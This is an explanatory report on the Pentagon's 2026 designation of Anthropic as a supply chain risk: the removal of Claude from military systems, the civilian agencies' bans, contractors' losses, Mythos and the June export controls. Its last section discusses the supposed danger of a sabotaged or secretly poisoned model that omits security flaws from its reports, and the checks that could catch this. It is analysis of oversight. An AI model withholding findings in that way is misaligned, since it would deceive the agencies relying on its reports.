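Other parts of the Pentagon had much more to replace. Claude was built into the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for analyzing classified data and ranking targets. Capital Brief, citing the Washington Post's sources, reported that Claude remained a key part of the US campaign in Iran after Hegseth's announcement. On 17 March Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, said it would take more than a month just to start moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*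 (2026).

By July, the Pentagon seems to have extended its deadline. The Air Force Research Laboratory told its contractors to remove all Anthropic products by 1 September, according to an internal memo that Breaking Defense obtained and the Taiwanese outlet TechNews described on 13 July. TechNews called this earlier than the Pentagon's own deadline, although 1 September is exactly 180 days after the March order. Later in July, the Pentagon's lawyer told Lin that the Pentagon expected to finish by 30 September.

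Emil Michael confirmed the later date on 10 September. He told reporters that "about 90%" of the classified work had moved to other models and that the rest would follow by the end of the month, Vincent reported. Michael said all the work on Maven and Palantir's other systems had moved "months ago". The 90% figure could refer to systems, users or tasks.

The main evidence that the Pentagon finished removing Claude comes from a contractor. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said on CBS on 11 October that Anthropic's AI had "already been replaced", with no effect on operations, according to *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026). Sankar is in a good position to know about Palantir's products, but by Michael's account those had moved months earlier. The slowest tenth of the work was outside Palantir's products. Michael's figure also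 left out unclassified systems and contractors' products, which the March order covered. The Pentagon had probably removed Claude from nearly all of its classified work by early October, but no official announcement of completion had surfaced by December.

Both men said the change had gone well. Michael said that military users of Maven liked the newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better than Anthropic" and found Grok "way faster than both of them". Sankar said that application developers could now choose among models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models (which anyone can download and run) such as Nvidia's Nemotron. But Michael had led the break with Anthropic, and Sankar credited the ability to switch models with driving Palantir's commercial growth, so neither was likely to criticize the change. Michael was also comparing new versions of ChatGPT with the military's version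 of Claude, which may have been old.

If the replacement really was painless, the Pentagon depended on Anthropic less than officials had feared. But it took about seven months, and a commander mid-campaign could not have waited that long. Sankar said that planning 1,000 strikes for a single day used to take 50 people two weeks, and that one person with AI can now do it in four hours. That is a vendor's estimate, but even a much smaller time saving would be hard to give up during a war.

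### What contractors did

Hegseth banned military contractors from commercial activity with Anthropic. Anthropic said he had no authority to do so, but contractors had little reason to wait for the dispute to be settled, since they could lose their military work if Anthropic was wrong. Capital Brief reported soon afterwards that defense technology companies were dropping Claude.

The government did not dispute that contractors had reacted this way. The district court found that, before Lin's order of 26 March, companies that used Claude in their defense work had begun to review their reliance on Anthropic, and many were looking to end it. Over a hundred of Anthropic's business customers had contacted it about the government's measures, expressing what Anthropic called "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". Investors had raised similar worries. This evidence does not show how many customers left.

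The broadest account of the damage is TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which four technology trade associations filed in the Washington case in April. They wrote of "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". Some of their members faced re-engineering products to keep their Pentagon contracts, and others had spent weeks trying to work out what the government's social media posts required of them. The associations were supporting Anthropic and described the harm mostly in general terms, so their account is better evidence that the disruption was widespread than of how much it cost.

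Much of the confusion concerned indirect uses of Claude. For example, an engineering firm's programmers might use Claude to help write logistics software for the Navy that contains no AI itself. Under the rules for Section 3252, the ban does not cover equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". The rules for Section 4713 are broader. According to TechNet, they cover anything a company uses in performing the contract, which would seem to include the programmers' Claude subscriptions. The associations complained that the government had given no clear guidance on what to do about code that Claude helped write before the designation.

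After Lin's March order, contractors still had to keep Claude out of their military work but could use it in work for other customers. A company with both military and commercial clients would have to keep Claude away from some of its staff, tools and code, and be able to prove it, so many would find it easier to stop using Claude everywhere.

After the appeals court upheld the designation in September, attorneys at the firm Blank Rome raised the same possibility. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, they suggested that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely. The law doesn't require this, but if many contractors do it anyway, Anthropic will lose some of the commercial business it would have lost under Hegseth's ban, which Lin struck down.

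The trade associations also predicted that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk. The largest firms have shown little sign of doing so. In May, about a week after the associations filed their brief, eight companies agreed to put AI products on the Pentagon's classified networks. Smaller suppliers may be more cautious, since they would find it harder to survive a designation or pay for a long lawsuit.

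### Forecasts and recorded losses

Anthropic told the San Francisco court that the government's measures could cut its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients by "50–100 percent" and reduce its total 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". The company was describing a scenario in which every measure stayed in force and it could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors.

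That did not happen. Lin blocked Trump's order and Hegseth's ban after about a month, which left the Section 4713 designation as the main restriction. The forecast for defense revenue may still come true, because that designation covers military contracts and the Pentagon has removed Claude from most of its own systems. The forecast of losing billions depended much more on the two measures Lin blocked.

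This also helps reconcile Anthropic's court filings with Amodei's public reassurance to customers in March. Most customers have no military contracts, so a designation limited to such contracts would not affect them, but Hegseth's ban would have forced many large companies to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Still, Anthropic had an interest in reassuring customers in public and emphasizing the danger in court.

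Anthropic's best-documented loss of a customer involved civilian work. According to the district court, a partner that paid Anthropic several million dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for work on a contract with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's parent, the Department of Health and Human Services, had announced that it was disabling Claude, so the partner was probably reacting to Trump's order to civilian agencies. It isn't clear whether Anthropic lost all of the partner's business or only the part connected with the FDA.

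| Item | Amount | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon agreement of July 2025 | Up to $200 million over two years | Canceled, with no public figure for what the Pentagon had already paid |
| Partner with an FDA contract | Some or all of a contract worth several million dollars a year | Recorded loss |
| Revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients | A fall of 50 to 100 percent | Forecast if every measure stayed in force |
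| Anthropic's total revenue for 2026 | A fall of "multiple billions of dollars" | Forecast if every measure stayed in force |

The Pentagon agreement was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Its $200 million ceiling comes to at most $100 million a year on average. Benjamin Todd's *AI wasn't overhyped* (2026) put the combined annualized revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI at $100 billion by July. Annualized revenue scales a recent period's sales up to a full year, so it is higher than what a fast-growing company will collect in 2026. If Anthropic accounted for only a third of that total, the Pentagon agreement would have been worth about 0.3 percent of its annualized revenue. On the same assumption, a loss of $3 billion would be about 9 percent, which would hurt the company considerably but not ruin it.

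Anthropic's growth in 2026 is weak evidence that the measures did little harm, because the company might have grown faster without them. Publicity from the dispute may also have won it some customers. Nobody has published an estimate that separates these effects.

Anthropic has also lost the chance to compete for military work whose value nobody has estimated yet. The Pentagon is extending AI to more of its networks, and the companies already on those networks will have an advantage when it awards larger contracts. Most of Anthropic's loss would come after 2026, so a forecast for that year alone would leave it out.

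### The civilian agencies

The other agencies moved faster than the Pentagon, mostly because they had less to replace. The General Services Administration (GSA) suspended Anthropic's models on USAi the same day as Trump's post. USAi gives federal agencies access to AI, so the suspension affected many agencies at once. GSA announced that it stood with the president "in rejecting attempts to politicize work dedicated to America's national security".

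The district court described what 13 agencies outside the Pentagon did between 27 February and early March:

| Agency | Response |
|---|---|
| General Services Administration | Suspended all Anthropic models on USAi |
| Office of Personnel Management | Blocked access to Claude |
| Federal Housing Finance Agency | Announced that it was ending all use of Anthropic's products |
| State | Told staff to cancel everything with Anthropic and remove it as a subcontractor |
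| Health and Human Services | Announced that it would disable its enterprise version of Claude |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | Refused a request to authorize a Claude model, then announced a general ban |
| NASA | Ended at least some access |
| Treasury | Announced the end of all use on 2 March and removed the models within the week |
| Securities and Exchange Commission | Told staff to take Claude off a website so that nobody could use it |
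| Energy | Paused nuclear security work that used Anthropic's models and sent the company stop-work orders |
| Veterans Affairs | Suspended access until further guidance |
| Homeland Security | Told staff to block Anthropic's tools with firewalls |
| Commerce | Removed Anthropic's products from the systems of several offices |

Few of these agencies took part in the dispute over surveillance and weapons. Some officials said they were following orders, and one State Department instruction listed the reason as "Per POTUS", meaning the president. The agencies' steps also varied widely. Veterans Affairs left open the option of turning Claude back on, while the Treasury announced a complete break.

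Lin's March order allowed the agencies to use Claude again but did not require them to. PBS reported that the administration then cleared the way for Claude's return, but it is unclear which of the 13 agencies restored it. Veterans Affairs and the others that had taken only interim steps could presumably reverse them easily. An agency that had already moved to another company's model might not have switched back.

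The compliance report that Anthropic asked Lin to require could show which agencies turned Claude back on and why the rest did not.

NASA shows the clearest sign of returning to Anthropic, though for a different product. It had cut off at least some access to Claude around the beginning of March. By mid-April, it was starting to deploy Mythos, according to news reports that the district court cited.

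### The government's interest in Mythos

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a program to provide Mythos to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity. It had already briefed senior officials at several agencies, and it later gave some government partners access. On 8 April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the Section 4713 designation.

Mythos was attractive because it could find weaknesses in software, so a government with early access could repair its own systems before attackers found the same flaws. Around the time of Amodei's White House talks on 17 April, the Office of Management and Budget was reportedly setting up rules to let agencies use the model. News reports also said the National Security Agency (NSA) had begun deploying it.

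The NSA is the most surprising user because it is part of the Pentagon, whose chief information officer had ordered Anthropic's products removed from every Pentagon system six weeks earlier. The NSA may have had an exception, or officials may have treated a cybersecurity project as separate from ordinary purchasing. Section 4713 lets an agency exclude a company from procurements, so it might not cover a model that Anthropic supplied free of charge. The removal order, as the court described it, had no obvious exception for free products.

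Mythos probably did little at first to replace Anthropic's lost revenue. The company said it had committed "substantial resources, at no cost to national security customers", to securing critical software. Anthropic gained goodwill and regular contact with officials. The government was still discussing the use of Mythos in sensitive work when Lin ruled in August. The district court noted that the government had offered no evidence to explain why it would collaborate with a company it considered an intolerable risk.

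### The export controls of June

Relations worsened again in June over the release of Anthropic's newest models. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of technology to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

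In *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Lawrence (2026) reports that a senior administration official blamed the controls on the company's "recklessness" in responding to concerns about vulnerabilities in one of the models, Fable 5, and said that it had damaged the government's trust. This explanation was unrelated to the Pentagon's contract. The official complained that Anthropic had not been careful enough, whereas the Pentagon had complained in February that it was too restrictive. Both complaints could be fair, because a company can be cautious about autonomous weapons and careless about a product launch.

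The government allowed Mythos, one of Anthropic's newest models, back first. In late June, before the general release, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick cleared it for companies and government agencies after deciding that "appropriate safeguards are in place", as Zimmermann reported in *US releases Anthropic's Mythos to companies after block* (2026). By then the Pentagon's designation was almost four months old, and the Pentagon's lawyers were still arguing that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a new model.

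The export controls interrupted Anthropic's ordinary customers more directly than the Pentagon's designation did, because they took away products those customers could otherwise buy. There seems to be no estimate of the cost. But the controls lasted less than three weeks and ended when the government was satisfied with the safeguards, while the designation has no end date.

### Public trust and private audits

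Tom Brown, a co-founder of Anthropic, did much of the work to repair relations. He spoke several times with Lutnick and with Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. According to *Lutnick* (Curi, 2026), personality differences had made the conflict worse under Amodei. Brown gradually took a more prominent role with the White House. At a meeting of G20 ministers in North Carolina in early September, Lutnick introduced Brown to the audience, and Brown praised a post by Trump in support of data centers.

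On 1 September an Axios journalist asked Lutnick whether he trusted Amodei. "We trust Anthropic," he replied. "They've done what we asked. They're back on the right side." The Pentagon's original deadline for removing the company's products expired the same day. Lutnick's department had removed them from several of its offices in March.

Michael responded on 3 September by posting on X that Anthropic was still a supply chain risk for the Pentagon and the defense industry. He ended the post with "Thank you for your attention to this matter!", a phrase Trump had used in his February order. *Top Pentagon official reaffirms Anthropic blacklist despite Lutnick comments* (Curi, 2026) concluded that the administration was "not entirely aligned". Michael was right about the law, because the Section 4713 designation was still in force.

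Trump also no longer considers Anthropic a threat to national security and has said the company responded "very quickly" and "responsibly", according to iTnews' *Trump no longer views Anthropic as national security threat*. He could tell Hegseth to withdraw the designation, but no report suggests that he has. Either he is content to leave the matter to the Pentagon, or his remark covered only Anthropic's dealings with the rest of the government.

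On 29 September, four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI in general, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). The White House set the first deadlines on 3 December. Six companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

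Anthropic has therefore made the same commitments to the White House as three companies whose models are available on GenAI.mil or power it. The accord doesn't give Anthropic a place on the portal or change what the Pentagon may demand in a contract. The audits could bear on one part of the dispute, the danger of secret tampering. If the auditors examine who can alter a model during training and who checks the changes, their findings would be better evidence about that danger than anything in Michael's memo. The government has yet to publish the standards that will determine whether they examine this.

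### What the dealings suggest about the claimed risk

The NSA's reported use of Mythos is the hardest of these facts to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. An agency that uses a model to look for security flaws relies on it to report what it finds. A sabotaged model could leave out a few serious flaws, and the agency might not notice until someone exploited them.

A defender of the exclusion could answer that the government may knowingly take a risk for something it badly needs. If Mythos was much better than its competitors at finding flaws, refusing to use it would have left government systems exposed. The NSA's unusually skilled staff could also run the model on an isolated network and check its results with other tools, which a soldier using Claude in the middle of an operation has no time to do. This distinction is sensible, but it implies that the Pentagon can manage the risk from an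 Anthropic model by controlling how people use it. But Hegseth had certified in March that no less intrusive measure than exclusion was reasonably available.

A defender of Hegseth could also argue that the Commerce Department and the Pentagon have different jobs. Lutnick wanted to know whether Anthropic had fixed problems with a product, while Hegseth needs to know whether a supplier will let the military do whatever the law allows. Anthropic has not changed its position on that, so it could earn Lutnick's trust without earning Hegseth's. Events in the summer also don't prove what Hegseth believed in March.

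That last reply is more convincing about Lutnick's remarks than about Mythos. The talks about Mythos began within weeks of the designation, before Anthropic had done anything to regain the Pentagon's trust. It still held to its two limits and was suing the government in two courts. If officials sincerely believed in early March that Anthropic might poison its models, something should have reassured them by mid-April, and the government has not said what.

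Lutnick's explanation, "They've done what we asked", fits the record better than a fear of sabotage does. Anthropic regained the Commerce Department's trust after meeting its demands. It still refuses the Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses", and the Pentagon still calls it a risk. On this reading, Lutnick and Michael both judge Anthropic by whether it has agreed to their terms, so they don't really disagree about the company. A customer may reasonably choose its suppliers that way, and the Washington majority's broad reading of Section 4713 allows the Pentagon to treat a refusal as a supply chain risk, even though refusing terms has little to do with hidden backdoors.
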